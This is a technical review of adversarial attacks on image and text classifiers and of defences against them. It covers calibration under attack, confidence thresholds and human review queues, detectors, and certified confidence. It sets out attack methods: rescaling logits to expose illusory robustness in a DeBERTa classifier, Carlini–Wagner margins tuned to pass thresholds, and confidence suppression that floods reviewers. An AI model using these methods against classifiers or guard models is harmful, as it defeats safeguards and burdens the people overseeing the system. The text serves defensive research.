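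The test used the same single-step attack as the training, and that attack seems to have missed some errors. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of digits altered to fool the original network, slightly more than when the attack targeted it directly. A more thorough search could have found more errors, and perhaps more confident ones.

Wu and colleagues used stronger attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD and a budget of about 0.03. For each of 300 random test images, they searched within that budget for a wrong prediction with at least 90% confidence. They found one for 26 of them, compared with 277 for a normally trained network.

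In a second test, they took 1,000 images that the network classified correctly and used PGD to raise the probability of each wrong class in turn, keeping the most confident error for each image. The table gives the percentage of images with an error of each kind. The last column is the percentage with an error at 90% confidence or more, divided by the percentage with any error.

| Network and budget | Any error | Error at 90% or more | Error at 99% or more | Share of errors at 90% or more |
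|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 20% |
| Adversarial training, 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 39% |
| Adversarial training, 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% | 68% |
| Adversarial training, 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% | 86% |
| Normal training, 0.010 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 99.8% |

With a small budget, most of the remaining errors are uncertain. At the full training budget, the network classifies about 65% of the images correctly, makes uncertain errors on only 5%, and makes confident errors on almost 30%. Adversarial training has therefore turned most of the confident errors into correct answers rather than uncertain ones. Uncertain errors are rare partly because the attack maximized confidence. An attack that stopped at the decision boundary would have made a larger share of the errors uncertain.

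At the same budget, the second test found confident errors on 29.7% of the images, compared with 8.7% in the first, so the search that produced the figure of 26 probably missed many such errors.

Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the loss of control near 0.03. Gradient descent may search only a small part of such a large region during training, and the region may be too large for a network to be confident and correct throughout. They propose training networks to give confident, correct answers only within about 0.01 and encouraging low confidence farther out.

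### Robust networks compared with normal ones

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with normally trained networks of the same architectures. In one typical pair, the normal network correctly classified 95.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images but none under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The robust network correctly classified 89.7% of ordinary images and 59.5% under AutoAttack.

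Their plots of mean confidence show that normal networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Under PGD, normal networks were even more confident when wrong than when right. Robust networks were less confident overall, and noticeably less so on their errors. The plots come without exact figures, but the researchers do tabulate calibration error for CIFAR-10, where lower is better:

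| Training | Ordinary images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Adversarial | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

These values are useful only for comparison. A network that is about 95% accurate and highly confident has a standard expected calibration error (ECE) of at most about 0.05, so the 0.67 on ordinary images must be on a different scale. On CIFAR-100, the robust networks lost their advantage under PGD, scoring 0.23 against 0.22 for normal networks. Grabinski and colleagues consider calibration error meaningless in this case because the normal networks were almost always wrong.

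A clearer measure is the AUROC, here the probability that a right prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. Grabinski and colleagues give it for several CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Training | Ordinary images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual | Normal | 90% | 9% | 83% |
| 18-layer residual | Adversarial | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| 18-layer residual, modified downsampling | Adversarial | 89% | 98% | 99% |
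| 28-layer wide residual | Normal | 93% | 28% | 91% |
| 28-layer wide residual | Adversarial | 88% | 96% | 98% |
| 28-layer wide residual, learned activation function | Adversarial | 90% | 98% | 99% |

The normal networks' AUROC was far below 50% under PGD, so a high-confidence prediction was more likely to be wrong than a low-confidence one. Adversarial training reversed this. The gain was much smaller under Square Attack, and on ordinary images the normal networks did slightly better. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust networks overfit the kind of attack used in training. The gain under Square Attack may also have been smaller because, in this study, the attack stopped once the label changed. That would leave its errors near the decision boundary, where even a normal network has low confidence.

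Besides adversarial training, some of the robust networks had additional training data, which none of their normal counterparts had. Confidence also depended on architecture. Two designs, one that normalizes features and weights and one that combines three networks, had unusually low confidence with either kind of training.

A network with lower confidence can still be poorly calibrated. Schwinn and colleagues examined 19 robust CIFAR-10 networks, many of them from the same leaderboard. Average confidence was 66.6%, excluding two networks with unusually high confidence and two with unusually low confidence. Robust networks of this kind typically classify more than 80% of ordinary images correctly, so they are underconfident on those images.

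This may help explain why *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025), a newer and broader comparison, found no improvement in calibration. It evaluated 326 ImageNet networks, including 11 adversarially trained ones with normal counterparts. The adversarially trained networks had an accuracy of 74%, against 82% for their counterparts. Their calibration error, a combination of two measures, was slightly worse, at 0.0068 against 0.0056, though a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Across all 326 networks, adversarial robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated. The study measured calibration only on unaltered images, so its results don't contradict the finding that robust networks are less confident in their errors under attack.

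*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports a more favorable result for guard models, which are classifiers that detect unsafe text. The original models tended to be overconfident. Training them to be robust to changes that preserve meaning improved their calibration at least as much as dividing their logits by a fitted constant did. The training was self-supervised, however, so this is only indirect evidence about the min-max objective.

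Adversarial training also does less to stop attacks from lowering confidence in correct predictions. An attack that lowers this confidence to 55% produces a loss of only 0.60, compared with 2.3 for an error made with 90% confidence, so the training objective gives such attacks little weight. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that adversarial training mainly corrects overconfident errors and neglects underconfident correct answers. In its example, a network recognizes a Samoyed with 40.1% confidence, and an attack lowers this to 2.3% without changing the answer. The paper proposes training on such inputs as well.

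Work from 2026 treats this as an open problem. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adversarial training does not explicitly enforce calibration on altered inputs. *CalCErt* (2026) warns that models that look robust in current tests may still be vulnerable to attacks on their confidence. Its method calculates an upper limit on how badly an L2 attack can miscalibrate a medical image classifier, but it leaves the network unchanged and therefore no harder to attack.

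### Training for uncertainty beyond the budget

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) attribute failures on perturbations larger than the training budget to the min-max objective. This objective trains the network to be highly confident in the correct class up to the edge of the budget but does not constrain it any further out, so adversarial examples often lie just beyond the edge. A network cannot sensibly extend high confidence in one class in every direction, because it would eventually reach images of other classes, but it could extend uncertainty in every direction without this conflict.

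Their method therefore changes the output that the network has to learn for an altered input. With K classes, the target is

λ × (100% for the true class) + (1 − λ) × (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^10

The exponent makes the target fall quickly. With ten classes, the target for the true class is 100% on the original image, 41% when the perturbation is a tenth of the budget, 20% at a fifth, and about 10% from half the budget onward. Half of each training batch is unaltered images, so the network still has to learn the right classes.

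Stutz, Hein and Schiele also change the attack used in training. A standard PGD attack lowers the true class's probability, which would often lead to the uncertain outputs that the method is designed to produce. Their attack instead maximizes the probability of the most likely wrong class, to find the confident errors that remain.

The new target can also improve accuracy. Suppose the data contain only two inputs, exactly ε apart and from different classes, and one makes up 70% of the data. Standard adversarial training pushes the network toward both classes at both points, so the best it can do is predict the more common class everywhere, which is wrong 30% of the time. With the new target, each unaltered input is labeled with its own class, while the other input, altered to match it, is labeled with equal class probabilities. The best network then classifies both inputs correctly.

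To test the method, Stutz and colleagues set each network's confidence threshold to accept 99% of the unaltered images that the network classified correctly. They combined up to seven attacks and kept the most confident error for each image. The table gives the error rate among accepted inputs. Adversarial training used an equal mix of altered and original images.

| Data and attack | Normal training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
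|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 (training budget) | 100.0% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.9% |
| MNIST, L2 3 | 100.0% | 81.5% | 0.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN), L∞ 0.03 (training budget) | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| House numbers, L∞ 0.06 | 100.0% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| House numbers, L2 2 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.03 (training budget) | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
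| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.06 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

Standard adversarial training gave little protection outside the perturbation budget and norm used in training. On MNIST, raising the attack budget from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the error rate from 1.7% to 100%. Confidence-calibrated training did much better against the L2 attacks on all three datasets, although it used only L∞ attacks in training. Networks trained this way also rejected every random-noise image that an attack had altered to raise confidence, while networks with standard adversarial training accepted 75% to 100% of them.

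Confidence-calibrated training does not reliably teach a network to remain uncertain as perturbations grow. On CIFAR-10 with twice the L∞ budget, the network made accepted errors on 92.4% of inputs, barely fewer than with standard adversarial training. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, had accepted errors on 81.0% of inputs in the same test, though with a network about ten times as large. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, confidence-calibrated training had an error rate of 10.1%, lower than the 16.6% for standard adversarial training but higher than the 8.3% for normal training.

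Its measured error rate also depends on how thoroughly the attacks search for errors. On house numbers, the most successful single attack run produced an error rate of 23.6%, while all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. For standard adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. The new target makes confidence almost flat near the edge of the budget, so gradients give an attack little guidance and a single run can easily miss an error.

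### Extreme confidence that looks like robustness

Very high confidence can also deprive an attack of a usable gradient. With two classes and a margin m, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the margin is

−1 / (1 + e^m)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit margin has size 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.0003 at a margin of 8. L∞ PGD can still use such small gradients because it takes only the sign of each pixel's gradient. But above a margin of about 17, the probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient is zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a small change to the image would cause an error. Defensive distillation resisted older attacks for the same reason.

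Very small logits cause a different problem, because the probabilities and the loss hardly change from one step to the next. Schwinn and colleagues address both problems by dividing the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplying them by a chosen constant before softmax. For their network with logits close to zero, rescaling alone cut accuracy under attack from 52.3% to 18.3%, and the complete Jitter attack cut it to 7.5%. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from the size of the logits.

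Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found the same effect in text classifiers. An attack on text cannot change a word by a tiny amount, so it typically tries substitutions and keeps those that lower the probability of the current prediction. If the classifier gives every prediction a probability close to 100%, useful and useless substitutions lead to nearly the same probability, and the attack has little basis for choosing between them.

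The researchers first created the illusion deliberately. They took DeBERTa, a transformer trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and divided its logits by a constant called the temperature. A temperature well below 1 makes the model extremely confident, and one well above 1 makes it extremely unconfident. Rescaling doesn't change any prediction, so every altered review that fools the original model also fools the rescaled one.

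They then found that training can create this illusion of robustness by accident. The DDi-AT method had seemed to make models much more robust, but one of its steps, normalizing the gradient during training, also made them assign almost full confidence to every prediction. Adding this step to normal training, without any adversarial examples, produced much of the same apparent gain.

An attacker can expose the illusion by rescaling a copy of the model with a new temperature, chosen so that the copy's confidence fits a set of labelled examples. The attacker then searches for adversarial examples on this copy and uses them against the original model. The table gives results under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words.

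| Model | Mean confidence on ordinary reviews | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after the attacker rescales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 97.1% | 17.8% | Not needed |
| Same model, logits scaled up | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Same model, logits scaled down | 50.0% | 21.0% | 17.8% |
| Normal training with gradient normalization | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
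| PGD training with gradient normalization | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| PGD training without it | 97.6% | 19.9% | Not needed |

Rescaling removed almost all of the gain. For the model with scaled-down logits, fitting the temperature to labelled examples left accuracy at 21.9%, so Raina and colleagues instead searched for the temperature at which an attack was most effective. They recommend that every robustness test include at least the simpler form of rescaling.

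Their confidence figures are also a counterexample to the pattern in image networks. PGD training, which for text alters the numerical representations of words, slightly improved accuracy under attack but did not lower the model's confidence. On reviews altered by another word-replacement attack, mean confidence was 86.0% after normal training and 87.3% after PGD training. With DDi-AT, mean confidence on altered reviews was 99.9%, so an attacker who got past the illusion would usually cause an error made with near-total confidence.

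Raina and colleagues also used temperature to gain some real robustness. They divided the logits by 200 during training, which forces the network to learn larger gaps between the logits of different classes. Without adversarial examples in training, this model kept 26.8% accuracy under TextFooler after the attacker's rescaling, compared with 18.8% for one trained at the normal temperature. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by one point, to 87.6%.

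## Can a confidence threshold catch the errors?

A confidence threshold catches errors from attacks that stop near the decision boundary, where the network's confidence is low. It misses high-confidence errors, which an attacker who knows the threshold can aim to produce. Attackers can also exploit the threshold by lowering the network's confidence in correct answers, which sends those cases to human reviewers, who cost money and have limited time.

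### The price of abstaining

A classifier abstains when it declines to predict or passes the case to a person. With a threshold t, the system accepts every prediction with confidence of at least t and sends the rest to review. A higher threshold lets fewer errors through but leaves more cases to review. If a review costs r, a wrong answer costs e and the classifier is calibrated, accepting a prediction with confidence p costs (1 − p) × e on average. Accepting it is cheaper than reviewing it when p is above

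t = 1 − r/e

Suppose a review costs $10 and always finds the right class, and a wrong answer costs $100. The best threshold is then 90%. A hypothetical classifier that gets 950 of 1,000 inputs right might produce these results:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong answers | Reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | $5,000 |
| 70% | 950 | 19 | 50 | $2,400 |
| 90% | 900 | 9 | 100 | $1,900 |
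| 99% | 700 | 2 | 300 | $3,200 |

Reviewing everything would cost $10,000. Now suppose the threshold stays at 90% and an attacker can alter some of the 891 inputs that the classifier would have answered correctly.

| Attack | Answered | Wrong answers | Reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9 | 100 | $1,900 |
| Confident errors on 100 inputs | 900 | 109 | 100 | $11,900 |
| Confidence suppression on 100 inputs | 800 | 9 | 200 | $2,900 |
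| Confidence suppression on all 891 | 9 | 9 | 991 | $10,810 |

The 100 confident errors all pass the threshold. The review queue stays the same length, so the operator sees no sign of trouble, but the system now costs more than reviewing everything. Suppressing confidence on 100 inputs doubles the queue but adds only $10 per input. If the attacker suppresses confidence on all 891, the classifier is worse than having none, because people review almost every case and the nine original confident errors still get through.

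These figures assume there are always enough reviewers. If they can handle only 150 cases, suppression on 100 inputs leaves 50 cases waiting. An operator who lowers the threshold to 70% to shorten the queue then accepts ten more of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Obadinma and colleagues warn of this kind of strain on reviewers. They also cite user studies in which a few confident wrong answers damaged people's trust in a system. Correct answers with low confidence also reduced trust, but by less.

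### What a threshold adds to the attacker's budget

If an attack changes the predicted class of 100 inputs but leaves each with 60% confidence, they all go to review and the total cost is $2,900, the same as for suppression. The main argument for a threshold is that it catches these errors without retraining and forces the attacker to move inputs further past the decision boundary to avoid review.

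In the linear classifier used earlier, the margin starts at 4 and falls by 39.2 per unit of the budget ε.

| Threshold | ε that sends the right answer to review | ε that gets a wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not possible | 0.102 |
| 70% | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| 90% | 0.046 | 0.158 |
| 95% | 0.027 | 0.177 |

Raising the threshold makes confident errors harder to cause and suppression easier by the same amount. A threshold of 99% would send even the unaltered picture to review, because the classifier's confidence on it is only 98.2%. The threshold also protects less when the logits are large. The 90% threshold increases the perturbation budget needed for an accepted error by 55%, but by only 27% if all the weights are doubled.

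An attacker who knows the threshold can set κ, the margin parameter of the Carlini–Wagner attack, high enough to pass it. With ten classes, for example, a κ of 4.4 guarantees 90% confidence. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can set κ higher still. The threshold helps only when the perturbation budget is too small to reach the extra margin, as it sometimes is after adversarial training. On the adversarially trained network that Wu and colleagues attacked, a 90% threshold would have stopped about four fifths of the errors at a budget of 0.010, but only about one seventh at 0.030.

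A softmax threshold also fails to reject some inputs far from the training data. Habib Zadeh and colleagues trained a small network to sort points in a plane into three classes, then rejected every prediction with confidence below 90%. This removed the areas between classes, where two classes had similar probabilities, but large areas without any training data remained above the threshold.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

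Researchers have proposed many detectors that look for other signs of an attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them. Many failed even against attackers who did not know about the detector.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt such detectors. In this analysis, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a picture at distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct class or rejects. Anyone who has such a detector can build an ordinary classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2:

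1. Run the detector on the picture received. If it gives a class, output that class.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 for a picture that it accepts, and output the class of that one.

The search always finds something, because the original picture lies within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong class. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

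Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can serve as a detector at ε if it rejects every input that has a differently classified picture within ε/2. But this detector may reject more of the ordinary pictures, so its accuracy on them can be as low as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

The theorem lets us compare claims about detectors with the best results for classifiers. One CIFAR-10 detector used a network with 5% error on ordinary pictures. It wrongly flagged at most 20% of those pictures and missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4.0. Even if none of these failures overlap, the system handles 56% of the pictures correctly. That implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at a budget of 2.0, but the best known classifier had 10% accuracy at that budget. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any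 known at the time. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The measure of distance must obey the triangle inequality, or the two halves would not add up to ε. This excludes adversarial patches, whose size is usually the number of adjacent pixels changed.
- The search in the second step may take any amount of computing time. For a deep network it is intractable, so the theorem does not rule out a practical detector that is better than any practical classifier. Tramèr argues that one would still be surprising, because a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power does.
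- Rejecting an ordinary picture counts as an error, but rejecting an altered one counts as a success.

The last assumption limits the theorem to confident errors, so it does not cover attacks on the review queue. In the example with 1,000 inputs, a detector that rejected all 891 suppressed inputs would count as fully robust against that attack, although it would cost more than having no classifier.

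Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector had 37% accuracy against changes of 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% against changes of 4/255.

### Detection by oversized logits

Some attacks go so far past the boundary that their logits give them away. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* sets an upper limit on the top logit for each class:

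limit = Q₃ + k × (Q₃ − Q₁)

On training pictures that the network classifies correctly, a quarter of the logits fall below Q₁ and three quarters fall below Q₃. If Q₁ is 15 and Q₃ is 20 for "cat", and k is 3, the network should reject any picture it labels "cat" with a logit above 20 + 3 × (20 − 15) = 35.

False alarms were rare. With k = 3, at most 0.07% of genuine pictures exceeded the limit on any of the five networks tested. A k between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the network, eliminated false alarms on the available data. The method needs only one pass over the training set.

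It is less clear how many attacks the limit catches. For each class, the researchers calculated what share of the range from zero to the highest adversarial logit lay above the limit. The average was 26% for MNIST, 68% for CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 89% for ImageNet. The paper treats this share as an approximate detection rate, but that would be accurate only if the logits of real attacks were spread evenly over the range. An attacker could keep every example below the limit by stopping the attack early.

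The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method can cap the logits, and they recommend the method only as a low-overhead first line of defence. Capping the logits hardly limits confidence. The network gave their unaltered picture of an arctic fox a top logit of about 20 and a second logit of about 5, enough for 99% confidence. An attacker can imitate those values for a wrong class and pass both a 90% threshold and the logit limit.

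### Detecting attacks that keep the predicted class

Attacks on confidence alone can be harder to detect than attacks that change the class. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on ResNet-50. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how neighbouring examples are spread out in each layer. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the data. SpectralDefense checks the features for unusual frequencies. The table gives each detector's AUROC for distinguishing attacked CIFAR-100 images from ordinary ones.

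| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | SpectralDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, changes the class | 90.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Black-box, lowers confidence | 54.2% | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Black-box, raises confidence | 63.9% | 78.1% | 52.3% |
| Gradient, changes the class | 93.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Gradient, lowers confidence | 64.5% | 83.1% | 74.9% |
| Gradient, raises confidence | 88.7% | 96.7% | 94.2% |

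LID was nearly useless against the black-box attack that lowers confidence. The low values for the black-box attack that raises confidence are less worrying than they look, because many of those images probably had confidence above 99% from the start, so the attack can hardly have changed them. The gradient version was much easier to detect.

Results also varied between datasets. On traffic signs, all three detectors had an AUROC of at least 87% against the gradient attacks, and SpectralDefense reached 99% against some of them.

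Even a fairly good detector can overload reviewers with false alarms. When the black-box attack lowered confidence, the Mahalanobis detector correctly classified 80.5% of pictures as attacked or unattacked. If its error rate were the same for both groups, it would flag about 195 of every 1,000 unattacked pictures, nearly twice as many as are sent to review under the 90% threshold in the earlier example.

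### Defences against confidence attacks

Obadinma and colleagues also compared ways to keep a network calibrated under their combined black-box attack, which lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) after the attack, in percentage points.

| Defence | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | ResNet-50, traffic signs | Transformer, CIFAR-100 |
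|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 61.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 64.3 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 56.8 |
| Recalibration with splines | 68.1 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 40.5 |
| Adversarial training | 43.1 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 51.9 |
| Training on confidence attacks | 50.4 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 53.7 |
| Misleading the attacker's search | 22.5 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Compression scaling | 21.8 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 13.7 |

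Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant, and spline recalibration maps confidence to new values along a fitted curve. Both worked well on ordinary images but were unreliable under attack. Training on confidence attacks, which the researchers designed for this purpose, did worse than standard adversarial training in all four cases. However, standard adversarial training reduced accuracy more, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88.1% to 79.0%.

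Before the attack on CIFAR-100, three highly ranked robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard had an accuracy of only 62% to 69% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 13.7 to 19.0 points. After the attack, their ECE was 20.9 to 24.8 points.

One of the more effective defences slightly changes the logits so that a black-box search moves in the wrong direction. It is designed to stop attackers who rely on the scores the network returns, so these results provide little evidence about attackers who can compute gradients themselves.

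Averaging the outputs of two different networks gave limited protection. The average of ResNet-50 and the transformer had a mean confidence of 92.0% on CIFAR-100. Attacks lowered this to 70.8% with the random search and 63.7% with gradients.

Compression scaling, which the researchers also designed, had the lowest error in three of the four columns. It is based on the assumption that an accurate classifier should usually be confident, and it squeezes all confidence scores into the top three or four of 15 equal bins. With three bins, every prediction has a confidence between 80% and 100%.

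A threshold can fail to catch the errors even when the expected calibration error (ECE) is low after compression. Suppose a network under attack is right on 88% of inputs, always with 45% confidence, and wrong on the other 12%, always with 100% confidence. The ECE is 0.88 × 55 + 0.12 × 100 = 60.4 points. If compression raises the 45% confidence to 89% and leaves the 100% unchanged, the ECE falls to 0.88 × 11 + 0.12 × 100 = 21.7 points. Both values are close to those measured for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Yet a 90% threshold accepts only the wrong predictions, both before and after compression.

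The researchers suggest that users could still discard a fixed share of the least confident predictions. This works only if the wrong predictions stay near the bottom of the confidence ranking. If an attack has moved them to the top, compression cannot move them back down.

### Certified confidence

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated radius can have a given effect, whichever attack the adversary uses. The most common method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and outputs the most common class. If that class has a probability of at least p under the noise, no L2 change smaller than

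R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about 1.5/255 per colour value if the attacker changes all of them equally.

The procedure first uses a few noisy copies to guess the most common class, then a larger set to calculate a lower limit for p. Because this limit is estimated from a sample, the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, often 0.1%. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) explains that the procedure abstains if the lower limit is 50% or less, and that the network needs special training to cope with the noise.

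*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) puts the number of samples needed for a radius of 4σ at about 100,000, with 99.9% confidence in the guarantee. This many are needed because p has to be extremely close to 1. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on p is 99.993% and the radius is 3.8σ, or 0.95 with σ = 0.25.

In these formulas, p is the share of noisy copies that receive a label, and the network could be unsure about each of them. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, certify confidence itself. They calculate a radius within which a class's average score over the noisy copies, or its average lead over another class, stays above a chosen threshold. If one knows only that the average score is p, the score at distance R cannot fall below

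Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With an average of 95% and σ = 0.25, the score is certain to stay above 90% only up to R = 0.09.

Kumar and colleagues obtain a larger radius by using the whole distribution of scores. An average of 95% can mean that every noisy copy scores 95%, or that 95% of the copies score 100% and the rest score zero. In the first case, none of the noisy copies has a low score for an attacker to exploit, so the guaranteed confidence falls much more slowly with distance. In the second, a small change to the picture could make the zeros much more common.

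Such a certificate directly limits suppression. If it proves that a class's score stays above 50% within the radius, it also rules out a confident error there, because no other class can exceed 50%. It does not prove that the predicted class is right, since an attacker who moves a picture far enough into a wrong class can obtain a certificate for that class. The system can rely on the certificate only if the attacker's change was smaller than the radius.

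Obadinma and colleagues applied this method to 100 CIFAR-100 pictures and to versions altered by their confidence attacks, with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies of each. The guaranteed confidence was somewhat lower for the underconfidence attack, though the error ranges were wide. Certified accuracy was 74% on the original pictures, 59% after the underconfidence attack and 76% after the overconfidence attack. The attacks were probably far larger than the certified radii. If they were applied to pictures enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, as the networks required, changing one square covering 5% of the picture by the full L∞ budget of 0.05 produces a change with an L2 length of 4.3. The results therefore show how smoothing performed against these attacks, which the certificates probably don't cover.

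### Certified calibration

A certificate for one picture does not directly limit the calibration error of a whole set of pictures. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) calculate worst-case limits for the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes.

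Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 90 are right, and certificates show that an attacker can move each confidence only between 80% and 96%. In the worst case, confidence falls to 80% on the right predictions and rises to 96% on the wrong ones. Counting only the predicted class, the Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.128. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 96 = 27.6 points, because the predictions that shared a bin with 90% accuracy now fall into two bins, one with 100% accuracy and the other with 0%.

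The Brier score sums a separate term for each prediction, so its worst case has an exact formula. The ECE depends on which predictions share a bin, and a small change in confidence can move a prediction to another bin. Emde and colleagues therefore search for its worst case with a mixed-integer program, an optimization method that handles such either-or choices, and obtain only an approximate limit. They also report that training a model on attacks against its calibration can improve that calibration.

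Recent work has extended these guarantees but still focuses on limited changes. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, from 2025, describes smoothing as a guarantee against additive perturbations, so a small L2 radius gives little assurance against an attacker who rotates or crops the picture. *CalCErt*, from 2026, calculates limits for each confidence bin separately. This is more useful for a system with a threshold than an average over all bins, because the error rate among accepted predictions depends only on the bins above the threshold. The researchers tested it on 220 combinations of 11 medical classification tasks, five kinds of perturbation and four network designs, and report that the limits are tight enough to be usable.
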